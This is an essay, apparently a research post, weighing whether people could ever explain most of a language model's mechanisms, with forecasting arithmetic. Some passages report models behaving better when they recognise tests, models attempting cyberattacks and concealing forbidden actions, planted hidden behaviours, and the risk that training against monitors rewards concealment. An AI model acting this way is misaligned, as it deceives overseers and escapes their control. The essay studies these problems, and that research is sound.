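Checking what a neuron's description can predict is a better test than asking whether the neuron seems to have one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper that Goodfire published on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another of Alibaba's models. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

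They first measured how many neurons matter at any one moment. For each piece of text, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of outputs from the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, or prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

Whether 2.9% is small depends on the standard. Suppose the model has a loss of 2 nats and the smaller network used for comparison has a loss of 3, an improvement of 1 nat. A 2.9% rise in the model's loss is 0.058 nats, so about 94% of the improvement remains. Someone who wanted to explain 90% of the improvement could therefore ignore most neurons at any given moment, although not the same ones each time.

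Next, they traced which earlier parts of the network activate each neuron and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious claim than the title of Cammarata's essay.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

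- Detection: another AI model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong outputs with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
- Writing: an AI model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

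The detection result is less impressive than it sounds, because when a neuron is rarely active, even an accurate judge can flag mostly passages that don't activate it. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both on passages that strongly activate it and on those that don't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron. The writing test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the text has to produce a record response.

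The simulation result is the most directly relevant to whether researchers could explain most mechanisms, because it measures how much of a neuron's effect a description recovers. Recovering 73% is far better than the 2023 results. But that figure is for replacing one neuron, and an explanation of most mechanisms would have to hold up when descriptions replace a very large number of neurons together, in which case small errors could cancel out or build up. The explanation would also have to cover attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one place in the text to another, which has no neurons of this kind.

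Other researchers have checked the result about how many neurons matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 public models need on each piece of text to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models needed more neurons in all four families of ordinary models tested.

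Someone who spent one minute on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than two years of full-time work to examine a single step of the model's output. AI agents could do most of the reading, but a person would still need a summary short enough to follow, and descriptions of single neurons don't provide one.

The post also found that the model in Goodfire's test is a little less sparse than the headline figure suggests, because the test left alone an extra expert that is always switched on. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, although it could work with 12% if the researchers ranked all the neurons together.

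Shone and Dunlap (2026) support Cammarata with a different kind of evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an article on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they examine what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in the model Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the answer "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

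Both approaches therefore suggest that networks combine concepts much less arbitrarily than researchers believed in 2023. This is a strong reason not to treat polysemantic neurons as evidence of opacity, but a weaker reason to think people could give a complete account of a model. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles in total. Even if people explained 98% of them, about 65,000 would remain unexplained.

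### From neurons to behaviour

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a perfect description. He worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve hundreds of neurons. Researchers do not have to examine every pair if most neurons simply add their effects together, but they cannot learn whether that is so from descriptions of single neurons. Head Topics reports that Nanda thinks a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits.

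The evidence on combinations of neurons is mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a single neuron rarely holds a fact. But the neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still understand how the model recalled it. Facts are a relatively easy case because researchers know in advance which concepts should be involved, whereas nobody knows which concepts a harmful plan would use.

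Cammarata argues that understanding accumulates as it does in a crossword, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing. He thinks it may therefore be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for something vague such as "deception", which probably consists of smaller parts that researchers can identify only by examining the network. If he is right, researchers might have to explain most of a network's mechanisms before they could reliably answer some specific questions about it. He calls the most optimistic version of this argument highly speculative.

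Tests on ordinary text may also miss the behaviour that matters most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that an early reason for studying networks' mechanisms was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had foreseen. A description's accuracy on common text is weak evidence of its accuracy in rare situations, just as a small average loss can hide a serious error on one input in a million.

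Researchers have made progress on some specific questions without explaining most of the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that had been deliberately trained into models. Finding these is similar to finding out whether a model acts differently when it recognises a test, although behaviour that arises in ordinary training might be harder to find than behaviour someone put there.

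The *Jacobian lens*, a method Anthropic published in 2026, works at a coarser level. It measures how a small change at each layer of a model affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Researchers can then list the concepts the model is ready to put into words at that point. Mowshowitz's *No Space Like J-Space* describes the results. The list typically has about 25 concepts, many of which overlap. When the researchers replaced France with China in the list, the model changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match.

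That is strong evidence that the model uses these concepts in its reasoning, and a list of 25 concepts is far easier to read than 286,000 neurons. The lens can help answer specific questions about deliberate reasoning, but it misses whatever the model does automatically. Removing the whole set of concepts impaired reasoning and translation but left most of the model's abilities intact, so the lens must miss most of its mechanisms.

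Some leading researchers now aim for less than a full explanation. By July 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had given up hope of completely reverse-engineering AI models. He thought that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would still be useful alongside other safety methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms. The team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

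Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Anthropic's models have attempted cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is also much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. A team under such pressure might stop seeking a complete account even if one were achievable, so the decision is weak evidence of opacity. If fewer people try to explain whole networks over the next few years, a continued lack of complete explanations will be weaker evidence too.

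## Weighing arguments about the system itself against the record

Experiments have explained some of what happens inside neural networks, but most of it remains unexplained. To predict whether people can understand the rest, researchers often argue from the properties of the networks themselves. Some think networks are too large and tangled for humans to understand, while others think anything so useful must have an order that people can find. A forecaster who starts with an estimate based on past cases has to decide how much these inside-view arguments should change it.

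### Arguments that networks will stay opaque

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue against explaining neural networks part by part. They call a network a complex system, meaning that it has a huge number of parts and many weak connections whose effects do not simply add up. Such systems have *emergent* properties, which appear only when there are enough parts. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They conclude that researchers should not expect to explain an AI model by its neurons and circuits either.

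These examples support studying complex systems from the top down. Meteorologists understand a good deal about storms because they work with pressure and temperature instead of molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying neural networks the same way. They prefer *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. If such methods keep working, people could answer some specific questions about a model without explaining what its individual neurons do.

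They also argue from the size of advanced models, whose weights fill terabytes. They think a usable explanation would ideally take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, because people can hold very little in short-term memory. Explaining a one-terabyte model would then mean compressing it by a factor of a billion. If that were possible, they suggest, developers could probably have made the model much smaller in the first place. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

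But most things people understand wouldn't fit in a paragraph. A mechanic who understands an engine looks at one part at a time and knows how the parts connect. An explanation also doesn't have to do the model's job, just as someone can understand how a library catalogue works without being able to recite it. The programmers who failed to find rules for pedestrians had no working network to examine.

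The argument about rare cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's size may come from handling situations that no simple rule covers. A short explanation would leave these out first, even though dangerous failures often occur there. This is a good reason to doubt that people could give a complete account of a model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare networks to people, who know more than they can tell. A driver, for example, often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. This shows that introspection is limited, but other people can study what someone cannot explain. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", and although few of them can state the rule, linguists have described it. Researchers can likewise study a network without relying on its account of itself.

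Finally, they point to years of disappointing methods. *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, but in 2020 researchers found that setting layers of the network to random values barely changed the maps. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons that handled one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

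The saliency maps are weak evidence about opacity, because a method that gives almost the same picture for a scrambled network as for the intact one would miss a simple mechanism as easily as a complicated one. The Chinchilla result is stronger evidence, because the researchers had found something real and it still explained only part of the behaviour.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's overall verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" was too harsh even in 2025. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) listed several cases in which studying networks' internals had led to better models, including a 2013 image classifier that was among the best of its time.

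Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, made a more sweeping claim at a Future of Life Institute talk in October 2024. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he said that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they might find interesting clues. He hoped instead that developers could break down the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts that people can interpret.

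That hope narrows the claim, because if people could read the steps of a system's reasoning, they could answer some questions about it even if the network that carries out each step stayed opaque. Bengio's remark also doesn't identify the fundamental reasons, so nobody can check them. Computational irreducibility is one candidate, and Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* connects machine learning and evolution to it, but irreducible processes can still have useful coarse descriptions. Without a stated reason, a forecaster can treat the remark only as a well-informed person's opinion, or add it to the list of claims that something would never be understood.

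### Arguments that people will be able to read them

Wentworth concluded from Alon's textbook that only a few designs work reliably in a noisy world, and that people can understand them. The conclusion may apply beyond genes, since Alon found many of the same recurring patterns in networks of proteins and of neurons, according to *Book Review*.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a related argument about neural networks. A network *generalises* if it can handle inputs that were not in its training data. It cannot have memorised the answers for those inputs, so it must have learned regularities in the data, which reflect regularities in the world. For example, if a network sorts new photographs into 1,000 categories and gets 80% of them right, when guessing would get 0.1%, something inside it must correspond to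 what photographs of the same thing have in common. A network trained on random labels may memorise them, but they contain no regularities from which it could generalise.

This is a convincing argument that useful networks contain structure, meaning that a description of what they do can be much shorter than a list of their answers. But people might not be able to understand that description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that compressing a file into a zip archive does not obviously make it easier to understand. A pseudorandom generator also has a short description, but that doesn't help someone who can see only its output.

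Potts instead argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He also points out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. "Designed" is misleading for mechanisms that come from training, but researchers can read and alter a network far more easily than a cell or a brain.

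In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, Quintin Pope (2021) imagined an alien handing over a collection of AI systems that nobody can copy, pause or rerun. Researchers have only 1960s technology and can insert at most ten electrodes into each system, all much larger than its circuits. Neuroscientists made progress on brains under similar conditions, though most people would expect little. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward, and this kind of stimulation has since worked in every vertebrate tested. Pope thought that developers who aimed for readability should be able to build systems that are easier to read than brains, because evolution did not select brains for being readable.

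The rat experiments are better evidence of control than of understanding, because an electric current in the right part of the brain changes a rat's behaviour whether or not anyone knows how the brain computes rewards. Pope also conceded that publication bias and overselling probably make neuroscience look more successful than it is. A conclusion about networks that developers could build does not necessarily apply to the ones they have already built.

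Good access also makes a long failure stronger evidence that a system is permanently opaque, because with good access people would fail on fewer of the systems they could understand. If decades of serious work on networks produce little, people who cite access as a reason for optimism should therefore become more pessimistic than others.

Access is not enough without good methods, as Jonas and Kording showed with the microprocessor. Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability had no real success story in AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, neither step required finding a circuit in the model.

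### Explanatory Optimism

Even perfect access would not help if a network used concepts that no human could grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*. A concept is alien only if nobody could translate it into terms that people understand, so the term excludes unfamiliar concepts that people could learn with effort or a good explanation.

The *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, given enough time and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. The weak form is close to the claim that researchers could explain most of a language model's mechanisms.

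Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a necessary condition for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, and say they give no argument for its truth. Its importance to the field doesn't make it more likely to be true. Medical researchers looking for a cure also have to assume that one exists, and sometimes none does. The principle is also not yet precise enough to test, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to future work to define the class of intelligences it covers.

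They do suggest where a proof might come from. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they suggest that explanation might be universal in a similar way, so that some minds could explain any other mind of the same class.

"Given enough time" is a serious limitation here. A person with pencil and paper could in principle work through a language model's arithmetic, but a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one piece of a word. At one per second, that would take more than 6,000 years, and the person might still understand nothing. Since only a realistic amount of effort counts, a system could be intractably opaque even if explanation is universal.

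### Whether any equally capable system would be as hard to read

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have blamed opacity on the giant matrices of numbers that store a network's weights, and have called for AI built from something more readable. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied in the 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that there is probably nothing better. Every known general intelligence consists of a very large number of simple connected units, and programmers failed for decades to build one any other way. Among such systems, digital networks are the easiest to read. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and in artificial hardware modelled on them, even measuring the strength of one connection could be very hard.

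1a3orn thinks most of the difficulty comes from the subject matter. A model that predicts human writing has to represent nearly everything that people write about. Any other program that predicted human writing equally well would therefore be very hard to understand, at least at first.

If this is right, a large model may be like an encyclopaedia, which nobody could read in full but where people can look up an article. The amount of content would then be a reason to doubt that anyone could give a complete account of the model, but not that researchers could answer a particular question about it.

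OpenAI's sparse models had much smaller circuits than ordinary models of the same ability, which is evidence that a model's ability does not completely determine how readable it is. But these models were small and expensive to run, so 1a3orn may still be right about the large models that developers can afford to build. 1a3orn's essay also allows that people could make current systems more readable.

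In a later online discussion, some commenters replied that people may not need to read the whole system. Developers could leave a store of a billion facts unexamined if they could read the part that sets the system's goals, which might be much simpler. Commenters also suggested restricting how developers build a system, as programmers do when they want to prove that software is secure. Nobody has built a highly capable system using either approach, so these replies are relevant to whether future developers could avoid opacity, but not to the chance that an existing model is opaque.

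1a3orn also imagines an astronomer in 1600 who sees Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations and decides they are hopeless, shortly before Johannes Kepler used them to discover the laws of planetary motion. The essay concludes that everything can be understood. One success cannot support such a general claim, and people are more likely to remember a table of numbers if somebody found a law in it.

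### The case for starting from similar cases

Most of these arguments sound plausible on their own, although they point in opposite directions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argued that people forecasting from the details of a case tend to neglect how similar cases turned out. Someone planning a building, for example, may dismiss each possible delay because it is unlikely. But if there are ten independent delays that each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is

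1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Kahneman and Tversky called the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take the *planning fallacy*. They noted that scientists and writers make this mistake even after missing many deadlines, and that people often make it even when they are penalized for it. Asking how long similar projects usually take gives a more realistic estimate.

An argument about a neural network can fail in the same way. If it has four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 41%.

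People also tend to be too confident in their estimates. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was because they make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. People who predict that nobody will ever understand a system don't get this kind of practice.

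Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to ignore the details of a case. They proposed a way to combine both kinds of information, using the example of a publisher estimating a new book's sales. The publisher's impression of the manuscript suggests 12,000 copies, but similar books sell 4,000 on average. The publisher then estimates how often they could correctly pick the better seller from two manuscripts. If the answer is 80%, their predictive accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast is

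4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

If the publisher could do no better than a coin toss, the accuracy would be zero and the forecast would simply be the average.

For opacity, a forecaster could similarly estimate how often they could tell which of two systems that nobody yet understands will be explained first. If they would be right 60% of the time, the accuracy is 0.2. Suppose the record gives a 25% chance of opacity and an inside-view argument gives 90%. The combined estimate is then 25% + 0.2 × (90% − 25%), or 38%.

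The rule is only a rough guide here, because Kahneman and Tversky wrote it for quantities such as sales and said nobody had systematically tested it. The accuracy is also hard to estimate, though Churchland's examples of scientists misjudging which problems were hard suggest that it may be low in a young field.

### Trouble with reference classes

Kahneman and Tversky considered three reference classes for a new book: books by the same author, books on the same topic and all hardback novels. A large class gives a more reliable average, but its members may have little in common with the new case.

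People can also choose a class that suits their conclusion. A pessimist about neural networks might choose "systems that nobody designed and nobody has fully explained", which includes cells and brains but excludes every success by definition. An optimist might choose "physical things that philosophers called unknowable", which includes the stars.

Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice to use more than one reference class and to think further if they disagree. Estimates based on past claims about opacity range from 14% to 75%, so thinking further means deciding which standard of understanding the forecast is about.

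Another problem is that people use "outside view" to mean very different things. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed several, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting an idea because it sounds weird. One model of when advanced AI will arrive was on Kokotajlo's lists of both outside views and inside views. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and complained that people gave the other methods credibility that only reference classes had earned. Kokotajlo recommends naming the specific method instead.

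A reviewer replied that people also misuse words such as "truth", and that this is no reason to stop using them. Another reader thought that arguing from patterns really does differ from arguing from mechanisms. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* keeps the narrower meaning, in which "outside view" is another name for reference class forecasting.

Kokotajlo's complaint applies to Wentworth, who described three arguments about opacity as outside views. Only the argument about Wentworth's own mistaken claims uses a reference class. The other two are a theoretical point about possible programs and a rule for interpreting failure. These two may be good arguments, but the success of reference class forecasting is not evidence for them.

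*The Beauty of Something Grown* compares neural networks to steam engines, which people used long before they understood the underlying science. The comparison shows that a useful machine can be mysterious at first and understood later. But it is a single case, not a reference class, so we cannot use it to estimate how often that happens.

### When an inside argument should override the record

A good inside-view argument rests on a property of the system that makes some past cases a better guide than others. That property should separate the systems people came to understand from those that stayed opaque. People should also have been able to use it to sort the cases correctly before the outcomes were known. If the argument meets both conditions, a forecaster can use the record of systems that share the property instead of the general record.

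"It is a complex system" does badly on this test. Of the eight claims counted earlier, all three that still stand are about complex systems: brains, large collections of atoms, and markets. But so are three of the five refuted ones, which were about living matter. Even if all the standing claims are true, the likelihood ratio is only

(3/3) / (3/5) ≈ 1.7

This would raise a 20% probability of opacity to 29%, though such a short, hand-picked list cannot support a precise figure. Complexity does not distinguish the cases well because many of the systems that people eventually explained were complex too.

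A system's complexity is a better guide to how much of it people will understand than to whether they will understand any of it. Economists can explain Hayek's markets, for example, in outline but not in detail. A language model's complexity is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone could give a complete account of it, but a poor reason to doubt that researchers could answer a specific question about it.

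Whether a system is grown or built is also a poor guide to whether it is opaque. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, connects the two when he describes AI systems as "grown more than they are built". But biologists understand many of the circuits in cells, which grow, and the output of pseudorandom generators, which engineers build, is a standard example of opacity.

Wentworth thought that biological circuits looked different from pseudorandom generators but could not define the difference, which might be robustness. How a cell senses its surroundings hardly depends on how many receptors it has, whereas changing one bit of a good generator's seed typically changes about half the bits of its output. People can check for robustness without understanding the system, but it is an unreliable sign that they could understand it. Engineers understand the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording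 studied, even though disabling a single transistor often stopped it from running any of the games. The worm's gut is hard to understand partly because it can tolerate the loss of a gene.

The difference might instead be that biological circuits contain detectable patterns, though detecting a pattern in part of a system is not enough to show that people could understand the rest. Biologists could detect the excess of self-regulating genes without knowing what those genes did, while no efficient test can find a pattern in the output of a secure generator. This criterion classifies both of Wentworth's examples correctly and would group a trained network with the biological circuits. But it would also put a file with a readable title followed by an encrypted message in that group.

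A more promising property is whether anyone selected the system to resist analysis. Cryptographers reject a generator if someone finds a pattern in its output, whereas evolution keeps gene circuits that help an organism survive, whether or not they are easy to analyze. Nobody selected the microprocessor or Thompson's evolved circuit to hide how they worked, and people understand all of the microprocessor and most of the circuit. Predictions based on this property can still be wrong, since codebreakers have broken many ciphers that were supposed to be secure, and markets are hard to understand even though nobody designed them to hide their workings.

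Ordinary training selects a language model for predicting text, not for concealing how it does so, which is a reason to expect a model to be more like a gene circuit than a generator's output. That reason would weaken if developers trained a model to avoid setting off tools that monitor its internal activity, because training might then reward it for hiding what it was doing.

Whether people have access to a system's parts also predicts, in many of the cases, whether a claim of permanent opacity has held up. Nobody can record the position of every atom or everything that influences a price, and the claims of opacity in those two cases still stand. But in 1835 Comte would have called the stars inaccessible too, because he did not realise how much their light could reveal. With a neural network, people already know they have access to the parts. Access is not always enough, though, because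 people can see every cell of an irreducible cellular automaton and still be unable to predict its behaviour in detail without running it.

A property that fits a few cases is easy to find when everyone already knows how they turned out. A fairer test would start with systems that researchers have only just begun to study, record which ones have the property, and check 20 years later which ones people have explained. Until someone does this, a forecaster should adjust the odds only modestly for a property such as selection for concealment. A forecaster who has already limited the reference class to systems that nobody selected to resist analysis has accounted for that property and should not adjust the estimate for it again.

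## A worked estimate for a large language model

Two hypothetical forecasters, one optimistic about understanding a large language model and one pessimistic, each estimate the probability that humans could never explain most of its mechanisms. By the earlier standard, explaining most of them means recovering 90% of the model's improvement over a smaller network after 20 years of work by a whole research field. All the forecasters' inputs are invented, and real forecasters would have to defend their own.

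The optimist starts from a prior of 15%, close to the 14% that the record suggests for single questions with an agreed answer. The pessimist chooses 50%, because explaining most of a model seems harder to them than answering one question and easier than explaining everything. That is halfway between the 25% that the record suggests for single questions, if consciousness counts as one, and the 75% it suggests for complete knowledge.

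They then choose q, the chance that the model would still be unexplained by now if people could explain it. According to Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. The optimist thinks this is very little effort for such a hard problem and sets q at 0.8. The pessimist thinks that researchers who can read every weight should usually have succeeded already, and sets it at 0.3. Dividing the prior odds by q gives

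optimist: (15/85) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.22, a probability of 18%

pessimist: (50/50) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.33, a probability of 77%

Researchers have also had partial successes, such as descriptions that recover much of a single neuron's effect. These results don't refute the claim, because they explain only parts of a model, but both people judge them half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Halving the odds gives 0.11 for the optimist (a probability of 10%) and 1.67 for the pessimist (about 63%).

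Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models, the pessimist expects 500 to be opaque and 500 to be understandable, with 150 of the understandable ones still unexplained. If partial successes turn up in 30% of the opaque models and 60% of the unexplained but understandable ones, that leaves 150 opaque models and 90 understandable ones. The chance that a model in this remaining group is opaque is therefore 150/240, or 62.5%.

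### Where the gap comes from

The pessimist's final odds are about 15 times the optimist's. The priors account for a factor of 5.7 and the values of q for a factor of 2.7. The successes don't affect the gap, because both people gave them the same weight.

Changing one input at a time also shows that the prior matters more than q. The optimist would end at 38% instead of 10% with the pessimist's prior, and at 23% with the pessimist's q. The pessimist would have to set q below about 0.14 for q to matter more than the prior. These two people should therefore argue first about which past cases resemble a language model.

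Counting the successes twice would lower the estimates to 5% and 45%, so the pessimist would think the claim more likely false than true. This mistake is easy to make because one method can produce many papers. If the pessimist treated five related results as independent and halved the odds for each, the estimate would fall to 9%.

The history of sparse autoencoders shows the risk of doing this. *The Story So Far* recounts that different teams using such methods on the same AI reported different results, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to text with no logical connection to religion. When a method turns out to be less reliable than researchers thought, every success that depends on it becomes weaker evidence. A forecaster should therefore ask how surprising each new result is given the earlier ones. If a second result from the same method is 90% as likely when the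 claim is true as when it is false, it lowers the pessimist's estimate only from 63% to 60%.

### Stricter and looser standards

The inputs should be quite different for the claim that nobody could ever give a complete account of the model. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher who favours aiming for full understanding, concedes that full understanding might not be possible. It also notes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest available measures. A commenter objected that answering even one question perfectly would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer.

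The loosest claim is that nobody could ever reliably find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers have made more progress on this question. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

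That is good evidence that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, but it does not establish how reliable the method is. In similar work on Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the pattern modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. *The Story So Far* points out that nobody knows whether this removed 1% or 100% of the model's awareness of being tested.

The table applies the same calculation to all three claims. The last input is how likely the successes are if the claim is true, compared with how likely they are if it is false.

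| What people could never do | Estimator | Prior | q | Weight of successes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a complete account | Optimist | 75% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 74% |
| Give a complete account | Pessimist | 95% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Explain most mechanisms | Optimist | 15% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Explain most mechanisms | Pessimist | 50% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 63% |
| Answer the question about tests | Optimist | 5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2% |
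| Answer the question about tests | Pessimist | 25% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 20% |

Each person's estimate changes by more than 70 percentage points between the strictest standard and the loosest, but their estimates never differ by more than 53 points under the same standard. If one of them says "it will never be understood" and the other disagrees, they may simply have different standards in mind.

### "Never" and "not in time"

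Someone deciding whether to rely on interpretability needs to know the chance of success by a certain date. An explanation found in 2060 would show that a model was not intractably opaque, but it would not help a company deciding whether to release that model in 2030.

If p is the final probability that the model is opaque, and understandable models have a constant rate r of being explained each year, the chance of success within t years is

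(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−rt))

Each person's q already implies a value of r. Suppose that serious work began six years ago, so that q = e^(−6r). Then r is about 0.04 for the optimist and 0.20 for the pessimist. Their chances that researchers will have explained most of the model's mechanisms are:

| Years from now | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 24% |
| 10 | 28% | 32% |
| 20 | 47% | 37% |

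The pessimist is more hopeful about the next ten years. Anyone who doubts that success is possible because researchers have not succeeded yet must think that it would come quickly if it were possible, so they cannot consistently expect it to take another century.

If the deadline is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20 years away, the optimist puts the chance of success in time at 30% and the pessimist at 31%. They disagree sharply about the chance that an explanation never comes, but this hardly matters to someone who needs one by the deadline.

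These figures assume that researchers continue at their average pace since 2020, but the claim allows for much more effort than that. The pace could also change suddenly, as it did in mathematics. AI agents can already write and test descriptions of neurons, so progress may be faster than it has been over the past six years.

The deadline is uncertain too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's expert panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. If it arrives by then, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI is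 two to five years away.

Delay can help if researchers need more time, but not if the model is intractably opaque. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for limiting exports of AI chips to China partly because a lead of one or two years might give researchers time to make interpretability work. In the example, extending the five-year deadline by two years would raise the chance of success from 15% to 21% for the optimist and from 24% to 28% for the pessimist.

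### Published forecasts

Amodei made the best-known forecast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would become a reliable way, much like an MRI scan, to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He worried that this might be too late, because AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

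This forecast is closest to the loosest of the three claims, because a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding most of what happens in the body. But a clean scan is reassuring only if the method would have found a problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that researchers often study a simpler stand-in for a network, such as a sparse autoencoder. The network may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in. Their survey of the field concludes that current methods are hard to apply to the largest models and that researchers lack a standard way to evaluate explanations.

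Eric Ho, who runs Goodfire, went further and predicted that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give the forecast less weight. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, by contrast, describes near-complete reverse engineering as "far out of reach", though it does not rule out success with more time and investment.

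*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, guesses that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it needs to be. Converting this to a date requires a growth rate. If the field took ten years to get 1/50th of the way and continues at the same speed, it will need another 490 years. If its total progress doubles every year, it will need less than six years from 1/50th, or a little over 12 from 1/5,000th.

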